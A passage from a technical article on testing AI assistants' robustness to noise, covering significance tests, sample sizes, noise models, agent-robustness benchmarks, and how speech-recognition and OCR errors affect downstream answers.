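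The exact version is safer when few outcomes change, and it can matter even in large tests. Kotawala describes two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, where the approximate test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054. Both values are so close to the usual 0.05 threshold that the choice of formula decides whether the difference counts as significant, and neither conclusion deserves much confidence.

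### How many questions and how many repeats

Testers should decide on the number of questions before they start, based on the smallest drop they need to detect. For matched questions, Kotawala gives the standard formula

N = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² ÷ δ²

where δ is the drop, σ² is the variance of the scores described above, z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real). When the drop is small, σ² is almost equal to the flip rate. To detect a 3-point drop when 12% of the pairs differ, the company needs about

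2.80² × 0.12 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,050 questions

With the present 400 questions, the test can reliably detect only drops of about 5 points or more. Detecting drops half that size would require four times as many questions.

Showing that a system passes can take even more questions. Suppose the true drop is 3 points and the company wants the whole interval to lie below its 5-point limit. The relevant distance is then the 2 points between the true drop and the limit, and the formula gives roughly 2,350 questions.

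Standard calculators make it easy to get this wrong. Many are designed for two separate groups, so users adjust the result for matching by multiplying it by 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. Kotawala tried this on five tools and formulas, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The right answer was 1,028 questions, but three of the five gave 515 because their starting figure counts the variance of only one group.

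If new questions are hard to find, the testers can run the old ones several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from generating different answers to one question from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. For N questions with K runs each, with and without noise, the variance of the measured drop is about

(σ²_questions + σ²_runs ÷ K) ÷ N

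so repeats shrink only the second term. In the example, the clean rerun changed 5% of outcomes. If two noisy runs would also differ on 5%, σ²_runs is 0.05 and σ²_questions is the remaining 0.066. With one run of each kind, the interval extends 3.3 points either way. Five runs cut this to 2.7 points and ten to 2.6, whereas asking five times as many questions once each would cut it to 1.5. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice: uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

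Five repeats won't suit every system. Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, most of the noise typically comes from generating answers. In that case, repeats help more than they do here. Judging how consistent a system is on one task also takes more runs than estimating an average. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used ten runs for each combination of task and model, describes the individual estimates as too uncertain, and recommends at least 30.

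Three runs of 400 questions produce 1,200 pairs of results, but these contain less information than pairs from 1,200 different questions. If the assistant answered every question the same way each time, the second and third runs would add no information, yet a formula that treated all 1,200 pairs as independent would still shrink the interval from ±3.3 points to ±1.9.

Resampling by task avoids this mistake. The testers draw 400 questions at random from their list, allowing the same question to come up more than once, and keep all the runs of each question they draw. They calculate the accuracy drop for this new set, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination of task and condition three times and used 10,000 resamples.

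Results on different questions can also be related. If one caller supplied 20 of the recordings, a strong accent could make all 20 fail together, so the testers should resample callers instead of single questions. Kotawala examined the effect of grouping related questions on comparisons between nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of a benchmark with 12,032 questions. When he treated the questions as independent, four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. Grouping the questions by subject raised that number to six.

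### Testing many kinds of noise

Suppose the company tests five kinds of noise: street noise, a weak phone connection, echo, missing syllables and a second voice. If none of them does any harm and the tests are independent, there is still a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one test produces a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.01.

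Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and detects more. The testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the first with 0.05 ÷ 5, the second with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.0007, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. The first is below 0.01 and the second is below 0.0125, but the third is above 0.0167, so the company can report a drop for two kinds of noise. It would have reported four without a correction and only one with Bonferroni's. Zhou and colleagues used Holm's method, as did Bu and colleagues, who combined it with the exact form of McNemar's test.

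Stricter thresholds require more data. At a threshold of 0.01, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,560 questions instead of 1,050. Stricter thresholds also make real damage easier to miss, so the company should not treat the three remaining kinds of noise as harmless without checking that their intervals stay below the 5-point limit.

For that check, the company doesn't need to correct for running several tests, provided the assistant has to pass under all five kinds of noise. A system that exceeds the limit under echo has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing the echo test, however many other tests there are. But if a system that deserves to pass has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it will pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The company would therefore need more recordings than the calculation for a single kind of noise suggests.

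## Choosing the noise model

The noise model sets the kind of errors testers inject, their frequency and severity, and how they depend on each other. Testers also have to decide whether to draw the errors at random or search for the most harmful ones. These choices limit what testers can conclude, because a measured drop in performance applies only to the noise that produced it.

### Kind and rate

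The kind of noise can matter more than the model under test. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 language models, most of them small, requests that each required a tool call, and added 22 kinds of noise. Typos and rewordings lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average. Temporary tool errors, such as a timeout, lowered accuracy by about 30 points, and misleading details about which of two similar tools was cheaper or faster lowered it by about 40. Testing with typos alone would have made all 21 models look reliable.

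In the tests with tool errors, the first tool call always failed. These tests therefore measure how much an error lowers the score when it happens, but not the average drop across all customer questions. If a timeout lowers the score by 30 points and affects 2% of questions, the average drop is only 0.6 points.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of calls in a task. At an error rate of 5% per call, a task with ten calls has a 40% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made tool calls fail or return corrupted data at several rates. A small model, Qwen3-4B, completed 64% of its customer-service tasks with working tools, 53% when 5% of calls went wrong and 22% when 40% did. Testers find weaknesses quickly at a high error rate because most runs contain an error, but they need a realistic rate to estimate how much performance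 the system would lose in service.

### Severity

The specification for the voice assistant kept the speech ten times as powerful as the street noise. Engineers write this ratio as 10 decibels (dB); at 0 dB, speech and noise are equally powerful. Different kinds of noise at the same ratio can affect speech recognition very differently. *Advancing Test-Time Adaptation in Wild Acoustic Test Settings* (2023) reports a speech recogniser's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. At 10 dB, the rate was 28.1% with an air conditioner in the background and 26.2% with typing. At 0 dB, it was 65.0% with the air conditioner and 44.4% with typing. Newer recognisers would probably make fewer errors, but testing with an air conditioner at 0 dB would still be quite different from testing with typing at 0 dB.

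Testers should therefore also report the severity in units they can measure where one component passes its output to the next, such as the word error rate of the transcript or the share of retrieved documents they replaced. They can compare these figures, unlike "severity 3 out of 5", with the company's own logs. Another team can also aim for the same word error rate with different sounds or a different recogniser.

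### Dependence between errors

Suppose the recogniser gets 8% of words wrong and each question has 20 words. If the errors are independent, 81% of questions contain at least one (1 − 0.92²⁰). If the overall error rate is still 8% but all the errors come from the one call in five that has a bad line, only about 20% of questions contain any, and those have eight wrong words on average.

Dependence between errors matters most when a system tries again. Suppose the recogniser gets a product name wrong 20% of the time, and the assistant asks the customer to repeat it. If the errors are independent, both attempts fail only 4% of the time. If the errors come from names the recogniser can't recognise, the second attempt fails too, and the figure stays at 20%. In that case, a test with independent noise would greatly overstate how much asking again helps.

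Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with tools. When failures are random, an agent that blindly retries may get lucky, while a sensible agent may score badly because the failure happened to persist. They therefore designed three scenarios. In the first, retrying can work. In the second, one tool is blocked for the whole task and the agent must switch to an equivalent. In the third, every route is blocked and the agent should pass the task to a person. The limits on random failures also affected the results. An agent with training and extra guidance in recovery completed 52% of tasks when no tool could fail twice in a row and each task had at most three failures, but 42% when the limits were three failures in a row and seven per task. The original agent stayed between 22% and 24%, so testing only that agent would have suggested that the limits made no difference.

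### Calibrating the noise from logs

To calibrate noise for the transcript, the company's testers start with a random sample of real calls, since a sample of complaints would contain too many errors. People transcribe these calls, and a program aligns each human transcript with the recogniser's and lists the differences. The testers then estimate how often the recogniser gets each type of word wrong, what it substitutes and how errors cluster within a call. They inject errors with these frequencies into human transcripts of calls they had set aside, and check whether the result resembles the recogniser's own transcripts of those calls.

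An overall error rate is not enough to specify the noise model. Suppose each of the 400 questions has 20 words, including one product name, and the speech recogniser gets 8% of all words wrong but 20% of product names. The error rate for the other words must then be about 7.4%. Suppose also that the assistant would answer every question correctly from a perfect transcript, that a wrong product name spoils the answer three times in four, and that any other wrong word spoils it one time in a hundred.

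| | Noise spread evenly | Noise calibrated by word type |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on product names | 8% | 20% |
| Error rate on other words | 8% | 7.4% |
| Overall word error rate | 8% | 8% |
| Questions with a wrong product name | 32 | 80 |
| Answers lost to wrong product names | 24 | 60 |
| Answers lost to other wrong words | 6 | 6 |
| Total answers lost | 30 | 66 |

Evenly spread noise matches the word error rate of real errors but reproduces less than half of the harm they cause. The same can happen wherever errors concentrate on the most important information, such as numbers or negations.

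Bug reports are a weaker basis for a noise model than logs. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues linked each of their 22 kinds of noise to a public bug report or a published study. When they rechecked the reports, they had to replace two that described something else, and four kinds of noise still had no single report that matched exactly. Even a matching report can show only that an error happens, not how often. Logs have gaps too, because a silent failure leaves no error message and a frustrated customer may hang up before asking anything, so people need to transcribe a sample of ordinary calls, including those that seemed to go well.

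### Random and worst-case noise

Let P(n) be the probability of error n in service, and L(n) the loss it causes. Random testing estimates the average loss,

Σ P(n) L(n)

while a worst-case search looks for the largest loss among the errors the testers allow,

max L(n)

Suppose a heater's name has 20 equally likely mishearings, and one of them leads the assistant to the wrong product. With random noise, the assistant picks the wrong product in 5% of calls with a misheard name, on average. A successful search finds the one mishearing that always fails. If the noise distribution P is well calibrated, the company can use the random result to estimate the failure rate in service. The successful search proves that a failure exists within the allowed limits, which is useful if even one failure would be serious. A search that finds no failure proves much less, because it may have missed one.

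Testers need to set the limits carefully, because a search without them will delete the question. The search will also pick out some runs that failed by chance, so testers should repeat every failure it finds and compare the results with repeated clean runs.

### AgentNoiseBench

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines noise from logs with a search for harmful noise. The team, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and two universities, labelled problems by hand in a large set of interactions between users and agents, counted them and kept those that were both common and harmful. User noise covers requests that are ambiguous, contradictory or padded with irrelevant details, and users who drift off topic or test the agent's limits. Tool noise covers failed calls, missing data, wrong facts, misleading remarks and irrelevant data.

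A language model, the generator G, writes the noise. It receives an input x, which is either a user's message or a tool's result, and rewrites it according to an instruction θ. The researchers kept the generator fixed and searched for the instruction that did the most damage to a reference agent A, OpenAI's o3:

θ* = argmax L(A, G(x; θ)), provided that the task stays solvable

They then used θ* for every agent. They added noise to two sets of customer-service and everyday tasks, τ²-bench and VitaBench, and to search questions, which received only tool noise. They ran each task four times. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the correct outcome and every step is valid, so a lucky guess after a failed call does not count.

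Nearly all of the 24 models in the study did worse under noise, losing an average of 20.8% of their clean score. The table gives success rates for five of them, all of which used extended reasoning except GPT-4.1.

| Model | τ²-bench: clean | Tool noise | User noise | VitaBench: clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
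| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They suggest that a model can often work out what a muddled user meant, whereas a tool's result may be the model's only evidence about the outside world. This is plausible, but there is no common scale for the severity of the two kinds of noise, so the tool noise may simply have been stronger. The difference is also large only on τ²-bench, while on VitaBench the two kinds harmed most models about equally.

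They also found that noise in the middle of a task usually did more damage than noise near the start or the end. Their results for individual kinds of noise are harder to trust. All 16 models listed have exactly the same score as in the clean runs on airline tasks with users who test the agent's limits, and again on in-store tasks with irrelevant data in the tools' results. Ordinary variation between runs should have changed at least some of these scores, so the noise may not have reached the agents, or the tables may contain a mistake. In delivery tasks, o3's score even rose from 39% to 56% when users added irrelevant details.

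The newest model in the study, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 models, several of them newer, on 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 45.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 41.0%. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, August 2026) also found that noise in tools' results was the main weakness of the seven models it tested. Stronger models have appeared since, and these scores may not apply to them.

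### Whether synthetic noise predicts natural errors

A noise model can have realistic categories and frequencies and still produce errors that differ from real ones in important ways. Direct evidence on this is scarce. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated their failures instead of taking them from real incidents.

One of the bug reports behind the typos in *AgentRobustBench* describes a user's typo that ended up in a tool's name and crashed the program. But Zhou, Yuan and colleagues told the model that wrote their typos to leave names, numbers and technical terms alone. That rule keeps the typos from changing the correct answer, but it also excludes errors like the one in the report. The small losses from these typos may therefore understate the harm from real ones, just as evenly spread noise understates the harm in the product-name example.

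The appliance company can check its noise model by running human and machine transcripts through the assistant, as Variani and Riley did with a search system, and adding a third set, human transcripts with injected errors. Suppose the recogniser's real errors make the assistant get 40 more questions wrong, 30 of them about unusual products, while the injected errors make it get 39 more wrong, but only 12 about unusual products. The noise model then predicts the total well, but a company relying on it would neglect unusual product names. The testers should compare results for groups of questions rather than single calls, because random errors will not hit the same calls as the real ones.

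### Whether the noise changes the correct answer

A language model that writes the noise may also change the task. Wang and colleagues require every task to stay solvable but don't report checking how often the generated noise met this requirement. In one of their examples, a passenger asks exactly how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the noise changes the tool result from one suitcase in economy class to three in first class. An agent that answers "three" has read the noisy result correctly. The task remains solvable only if the agent can get the right figure another way, such as through a second call, and has a reason to try.

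Zhou, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate, from 1 to 5, how well the meaning had survived in 196 pairs of original and altered texts. No pair scored 2 or less, but with a sample of this size, the true share of such failures could still be about 1.5%, even if GPT-5.4 made no mistakes. A few pairs scored 3, including one in which "standard deviation" had become "variance measure". Tian and colleagues had people review every task to confirm that the original answer was correct and that the agent could still reach it, which is stronger evidence but takes more work.

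The testers should keep some unsolvable cases, because real customers do call from places where nobody could understand them. They should sort the altered questions by whether the correct answer stays the same, changes or is no longer available. Staff could listen to each noisy recording. If they can't make out the number of days, the correct response is to ask the customer to repeat it, and the scoring has to give credit for that. Chen and colleagues used impossible tasks in training but left them out of their main evaluation, because the benchmarks they had built on gave no credit for stopping correctly.

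Whether the task can still be solved also depends on where testers inject the noise. If they change "fifteen" to "fifty" in the transcript, the answer writer can't tell what the customer said. A wrong answer then shows that the assistant needs another safeguard, such as reading the number back to the customer. It doesn't mean that the answer writer is weak.

### Whether noise tuned on one agent is fair to others

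Wang and colleagues argue that noise that disrupts a strong agent such as o3 will usually disrupt other agents too, and that using the same noise generator for every agent makes the comparison fair. But the search for disruptive noise may have found weaknesses peculiar to o3, which would put o3 at a disadvantage.

Their results show no sign of this. On τ²-bench, o3 kept 81% of its clean score under tool noise, more than any other model, while GPT-5.2 kept 75% and GPT-4.1 kept 54%. But o3 may simply be robust, and its lead might have been larger without the tuning. The agents also faced different errors, because the generator responds to each message or tool result, and these differ when agents take different routes through a task.

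It would be fairer to tune a separate noise generator on each of several agents, then test each agent with the generators tuned on the others. This costs more and may not be worth it for a company with only one system to test. Random noise calibrated from the company's own logs is probably a better basis for choosing between two suppliers, with tuned noise reserved for finding weaknesses.

### Whether training on the noise inflates the score

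A model may score well because its developers trained it on the same kinds of noise. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ambiguous, contradictory and padded requests and with failed, incomplete, misleading and padded tool results. They then tested the agents on AgentNoiseBench, which uses the same categories of noise and shares several authors with the paper. On delivery tasks, adding noise to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its success rate from 16.0% to 21.5% when the test included noise, but only from 21.25% to 22.25% when it didn't. The improvement is useful if customers encounter those kinds of noise, but it isn't evidence that the model can handle other kinds.

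Zhou, Yuan and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained a small model on different data and tested it with misleading tool details:

| Training data | Accuracy with misleading tool details |
|---|---|
| No noise | 18.8% |
| Other kinds of noise only | 23.0% |
| Same amount of data, with misleading tool details included | 30.3% |

Training on other kinds of noise produced 4.2 points of the 11.5-point gain, and the remaining 7.3 appeared only when the training included the kind used in the test. Training without any temporary tool errors still reduced the loss from such errors from 31.5 to 23.1 points, apparently because the model gave up less often after a failed call. A good score after noise training therefore reflects both real robustness and familiarity with the test, in proportions that will vary.

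To tell them apart, testers need clean and noisy versions of both the training and the test. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) uses this design for agents that learn skills from experience, with noise in the learning, the evaluation, both or neither. Testing with a kind of noise that never appears in training shows how far the benefit extends. A company that buys its model usually can't control the training, and the supplier may have trained on any public benchmark, including AgentNoiseBench, whose code is available online. The company can still keep some of its own recordings and noise types private and use them only for the final test.

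## Perturbing speech and scanned pages before they become text

Testers can add sound to a recording, so that any errors in the transcript come from the speech recogniser, or they can leave the audio alone and write mistakes into the transcript. They have the same choice with systems that use optical character recognition (OCR) to read scanned pages.

### Adding sound to the recording

To reach a chosen ratio of speech to noise in decibels, known as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), testers multiply the noise by

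a = √[P_speech ÷ (P_noise × 10^(SNR ÷ 10))]

before adding it to the recording, where P is average power. If the speech is four times as powerful as a clip of street noise and the target is 10 dB, a = √(4 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.63. Testers should measure the speech only while the customer is talking, because long pauses lower the average and would make the added noise too quiet.

Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, turned this into a full procedure. They generated clean speech from written transcripts, added echo and office sounds at five signal-to-noise ratios, transcribed the results with OpenAI's Whisper, and gave the transcripts to four small language models. They looked for the lowest word error rate at which a model scored significantly worse than with a perfect transcript. For meeting summaries it was about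 20%, ranging from 7% to 30% between models. A small test has wide margins of error, so it will make any model look more tolerant of transcription errors than it is.

This procedure tests the recogniser and everything after it together, using errors that the recogniser really makes. It needs a clean spoken condition for comparison, because speech can lower performance even without added noise. In *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in writing, while the best voice agent completed 51% with studio-quality audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. Of the 47-point gap between 85% and 38%, 34 points were already present with studio-quality audio, so the harsher conditions account for only 13.

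Some failures appear only when the noise is in the audio, so a tester who only edits transcripts would miss them. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), voice agents completed 38.7% of calls when the audio was clean. The rate fell to 8.6% with a television in the background and 27.4% with café chatter, but rose to 41.4% with street noise. Some agents mistook the television for the caller and answered it, or cancelled their own replies. The test left noise reduction off for some agents, so a finished product might perform better. The conversations also varied from call to call, which probably explains why street noise seemed to help.

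### Editing the transcript

Editing the transcript bypasses the speech recogniser, so testers can see how the later components alone handle a chosen error. They can repeat the error exactly and change one word at a time, which is nearly impossible when perturbing the audio.

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, used this control to compare kinds of words. They took transcripts of 210 spoken requests for a software tool to do something, such as set a temperature, and made seven versions of each, with one edit per version. For example, they changed a number ("22" to "32") in one version and a function word ("the" to "a") in another. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then chose the tool call, which they compared with the speaker's original request.

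| Word changed | Calls that became wrong | Calls that became right | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 40 | 4 | 17.1 |
| Word that signals the intent | 30 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Other value the tool needs | 24 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Function word | 8 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Other word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

A second model gave the same order. The size of the losses is harder to interpret. Each number supplied a value for the tool call, so changing it should have made almost every previously correct call wrong, but only 51 of 210 became wrong. The paper doesn't explain why so many stayed correct.

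Transcripts can also differ from speech because software tidied them. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) altered written questions to resemble dictated ones and gave them to five small language models. Dropping articles and prepositions lowered accuracy by 0.2% of its original value. Replacing up to three words per question with words that sound alike, while leaving numbers unchanged, lowered it by 0.4%. Compressing the questions into concise prose, as some dictation tools do, lowered it by 24%. Compression changed the meaning of some questions, but accuracy still fell by 15% among those that a model judged to have kept their meaning. The voice assistant's query rewriter also compresses what the customer said, so it could lower accuracy even with a perfect transcript.

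Asking the same clean question twice changed 7.5% of outcomes in that study, which is a high noise floor. Hu, Segura and colleagues edited text instead of playing synthetic speech to a recogniser because a synthetic voice articulates so clearly that the recogniser returns almost exactly the original text. Producing realistic recognition errors requires recordings of people, or a transcript edited to follow the error patterns in the company's logs.

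### What recognition errors do to the answers

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, converted 1,500 written Korean questions to synthetic speech and added noise at seven signal-to-noise ratios, from 20 dB down to −10 dB. Whisper transcribed the speech, and four language models answered the transcribed questions using the relevant passage. At 5 dB, Whisper got 6.9% of characters wrong, and the models kept 96% to 97% of their score on the original written questions. At −10 dB, Whisper got half the characters wrong, and the models kept 63% to 71%. Stronger and weaker models lost about the same share of their scores, so Jung and Choi conclude that most of the loss comes from information already missing from the transcript. Warning the models in the prompt about possible recognition errors didn't reliably help, and it made one model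 noticeably worse.

They also collected 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. A Korean character represents a whole syllable, and many syllables have their own meaning, so one wrong character can turn "the Qing dynasty" into "the first dynasty". Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer to 53.4% of these questions, compared with 72.9% of all the true questions. The errors may not account for the whole difference, because questions that are hard to transcribe may also be hard to answer, and Jung and Choi don't give the model's score on the same questions without the error.

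In *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) made the matched comparison with human speech. They took 2,001 quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, from YouTube videos and had people check the transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question, and Gemini also graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Word error rate | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
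| True transcript | – | 3.63 |
| Transcript from Seamless | 30.3% | 3.40 |
| Transcript from IndicWhisper | 35.2% | 3.09 |
| The audio itself | – | 3.28 |

Seamless, the better recogniser, got nearly a third of words wrong, yet more than four fifths of the grades were the same as with the true transcripts. Grades fell for 11.9% of questions and rose for 4.8%. The gains are probably ordinary variation, in which case some of the losses are too. Other answers went wrong because of one or two words. Seamless misheard the Telugu word for ringworm in "What causes ringworm?", and the model answered "heat" instead of "fungus". The true loss may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers used Seamless to find the questions in the videos and may have missed those it garbled most.

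### Why some chains beat direct-audio models and others lose

A direct-audio model processes speech without first transcribing it. Researchers disagree about whether such models handle noise better than a chain of a speech recogniser and a language model. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested four direct-audio models against chains built on Whisper, using synthetic speech and babble, the sound of several people talking at once. Where possible, the chain contained the same language model as the direct-audio model, to control for differences in reasoning ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no such match, was 2.0 points better than the strongest chain at judging whether a clean spoken sentence was positive or negative. At 0 dB it was 5.6 points worse, so a company that tested only on clean recordings would have chosen the less accurate system for a noisy room.

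In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) also used Whisper and babble but found the opposite on spoken commands. Jung and Choi found the same on Korean questions with other background noises. Both studies used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as the direct-audio model and the closely related Qwen2.5-7B in the chain.

| Study and task | Clean: direct audio | Clean: chain | 0 dB: direct audio | 0 dB: chain |
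|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billa, positive or negative | 90.4% | 88.4% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, smart-home commands | 99.3% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 60.2% |
| Choi and colleagues, function calls | 90.2% | 89.7% | 55.3% | 44.8% |
| Jung and Choi, Korean questions | 76.1% | 72.3% | 72.5% | 67.8% |

The task is probably part of the explanation. With the same recogniser at 0 dB, the chain lost 2.6 points on judging sentiment and 38 points on smart-home commands. Several words in a sentence usually hint at its mood, so a few errors do little harm, but a command may have only two words. When Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", the language model had only the word "feet" to work with and tried to switch the feet off. The direct-audio model still had the sound and what it had learned about household commands, and it turned down the heat.

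A transcript helps by fixing the exact words. When a speaker asked for rap music, the direct-audio model chose rock, but the chain had the word "rap" in its transcript and chose correctly. Choi and colleagues found that direct audio clearly improved recognition of what the speaker wanted done, but gave mixed results for names and other details.

The quality of the recogniser also matters. Billa credits the chains' resilience to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. In the Telugu study, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers, direct audio did better than the chain with IndicWhisper but worse than the chain with Seamless. The choice of direct-audio model may matter just as much. The two studies that favour direct audio share authors and both used Qwen2.5-Omni, which Billa didn't test, so the effect of the task can't be separated from that of the model.

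Removing the transcript doesn't necessarily remove the error. Billa describes a question about a "mountie", a Canadian police officer, in which both a chain and a direct-audio model misrecognized the word as "Amante" and answered New York instead of Toronto. Without a transcript to check, such a mistake would be harder for a tester to see.

### Damaging scanned pages

Suppose the appliance company scans its old warranty leaflets so that the assistant can search them. Testers can test the whole route from page to answer by blurring the images or adding stains and watermarks before running the OCR program. They can test only the retriever and the answer writer by putting errors straight into the extracted text. Either way, they have to rebuild the search index afterwards, or the retriever will keep using the clean passages.

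*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used both procedures in its benchmark, OHRBench, which contains 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions about them. The researchers produced errors that change the meaning by damaging the images in eight ways and then running three OCR programs on them. They adjusted the damage until a colleague could no longer tell altered pages from naturally worn ones. They produced formatting errors by making rule-based edits to the correct text, such as adding bold commands or converting a table from one markup language to another.

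The retrieval score measured how much of the evidence appeared in the retrieved text. The generation score measured how well the language model answered when given the right page. Severe meaning-changing errors cut both scores by nearly half for most retrievers and models. Formatting errors hardly affected scores on questions about plain text. On tables, formulas and charts, they lowered retrieval by up to 12.7% and generation by up to 9.1%, though the largest model lost less. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well handle formatting errors better.

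OHRBench also gave early evidence that the accuracy of a page's transcription is a poor predictor of answer quality. Edit distance, the usual measure of accuracy, counts the character changes needed to correct the text. The program MinerU had a lower edit distance than Marker (0.24 versus 0.28), but its text led to a lower retrieval score (50.1 versus 56.6).

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, found a wider gap with 570 difficult business documents. One contract had "ninety (90)" and "$5,000" struck through. The OCR program read every character correctly but dropped the strikethroughs, leaving a deadline of "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the language model's answer attributed the contradiction to poor drafting. For documents where styling carries meaning, OCR accuracy averaged 82.9%, but only about 53% of answers were correct. For watermarked documents,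 OCR accuracy was 80.5%, yet 90.2% of answers were correct because the surrounding text made up for damaged characters. The researchers wrote the questions about styled documents by hand to refer to features such as underlining, so accuracy would probably drop less on ordinary questions about the same documents.

Comparing the drop in retrieval with the drop in correct answers helped show where the errors arose. With one OCR program, very long pages lowered the share of evidence retrieved by 21.8 points and correct answers by 20.2, so most of the harm came from passages the retriever missed. Styled documents lowered retrieval by 10.6 points and correct answers by 41.2. The retriever often found the right passage in these documents, but the passage had lost the styling that the answer depended on.

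### Scoring the words that carry the task

Word error rate treats every word alike, so it can miss much of the harm, as in the product-name example, but it can still rank similar recognisers. Wang, Su and Xiong ran 594 spoken requests through three recognisers with word error rates of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%. The share of correct tool calls fell in the same order, from 82.3% with true transcripts to 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9%. They also tried to predict which single edits would spoil a call. Their predictor ranked a harmful edit above a harmless one 62% of the time when it used only the request's length and source and the amount and type of editing, where guessing would give 50%. Adding measures of meaning and the role of the changed word raised this to 78%.

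An average can also hide improvements. *Agentic-GER* (2026) describes a method for correcting technical terms in transcripts. The method reduced errors in those terms for every recogniser and language tested, but in most cases the overall error rate changed by less than 4% of its value, and sometimes rose slightly.

To score the words that matter, the company's testers first mark the items in each human transcript that the answer depends on. In customer service, recognisers often get these items wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found errors concentrated in names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. Two people should mark a sample independently, before seeing any of the assistant's answers, to check that they agree. A program then aligns the recogniser's transcript with the human one and counts the marked items that are wrong.

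An item should count as correct only if all of it is right, because half an order number is useless. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) applies the same rule in its entity error rate for names and terms. The program should treat "15" and "fifteen" as the same and flag important words that the recogniser added, such as a "not" that the customer never said.

In the heater question, the four marked items are "heaters", "fifteen days", "opened" and "send back".

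| Recogniser's transcript | Word errors (of 21) | Marked items wrong (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| "I've had one of your heaters for fifteen days and I opened a box. Can I still send back?" | 4 | 0 |
| "Hi, I've had one of your heaters for fifty days and I've opened the box. Can I still send it back?" | 1 | 1 |

The first transcript has four times the word error rate of the second, but only the second leads to a wrong answer.

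To compare recognisers, testers can combine these counts with the results of transcript editing:

predicted lost answers = Σ n_r × l_r

where n_r is the number of errors in words of type r, and l_r is the share of answers lost when testers change one word of that type. Suppose changing a number loses half the answers and changing a function word loses 1%. A recogniser that gets 20 numbers and 300 function words wrong would lose about 13 answers. One that gets 60 numbers and 160 function words wrong would lose about 32, despite making 100 fewer errors. The sum is only a rough guide, because a question with two errors can fail only once.

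A good score on marked items isn't enough to predict how the whole system will perform. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), accuracy on names and codes correlated closely with task completion. But of two systems with the same recogniser and similar accuracy, the one with GPT-5.4 completed noticeably more tasks than the one with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

For scanned pages, testers can mark the evidence for each answer in the same way, including any table headings or crossed-out text it depends on. They should compare the important values directly instead of relying on overall similarity. OHRBench, for example, treats a question as unaffected by OCR errors if more than 95% of its evidence text survives. In a 200-character passage about returns, changing "30 days" to "80 days" leaves 99.5% of the characters intact, so the question would count as unaffected even though the deadline is wrong.

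## Perturbing queries, rankings and retrieved documents

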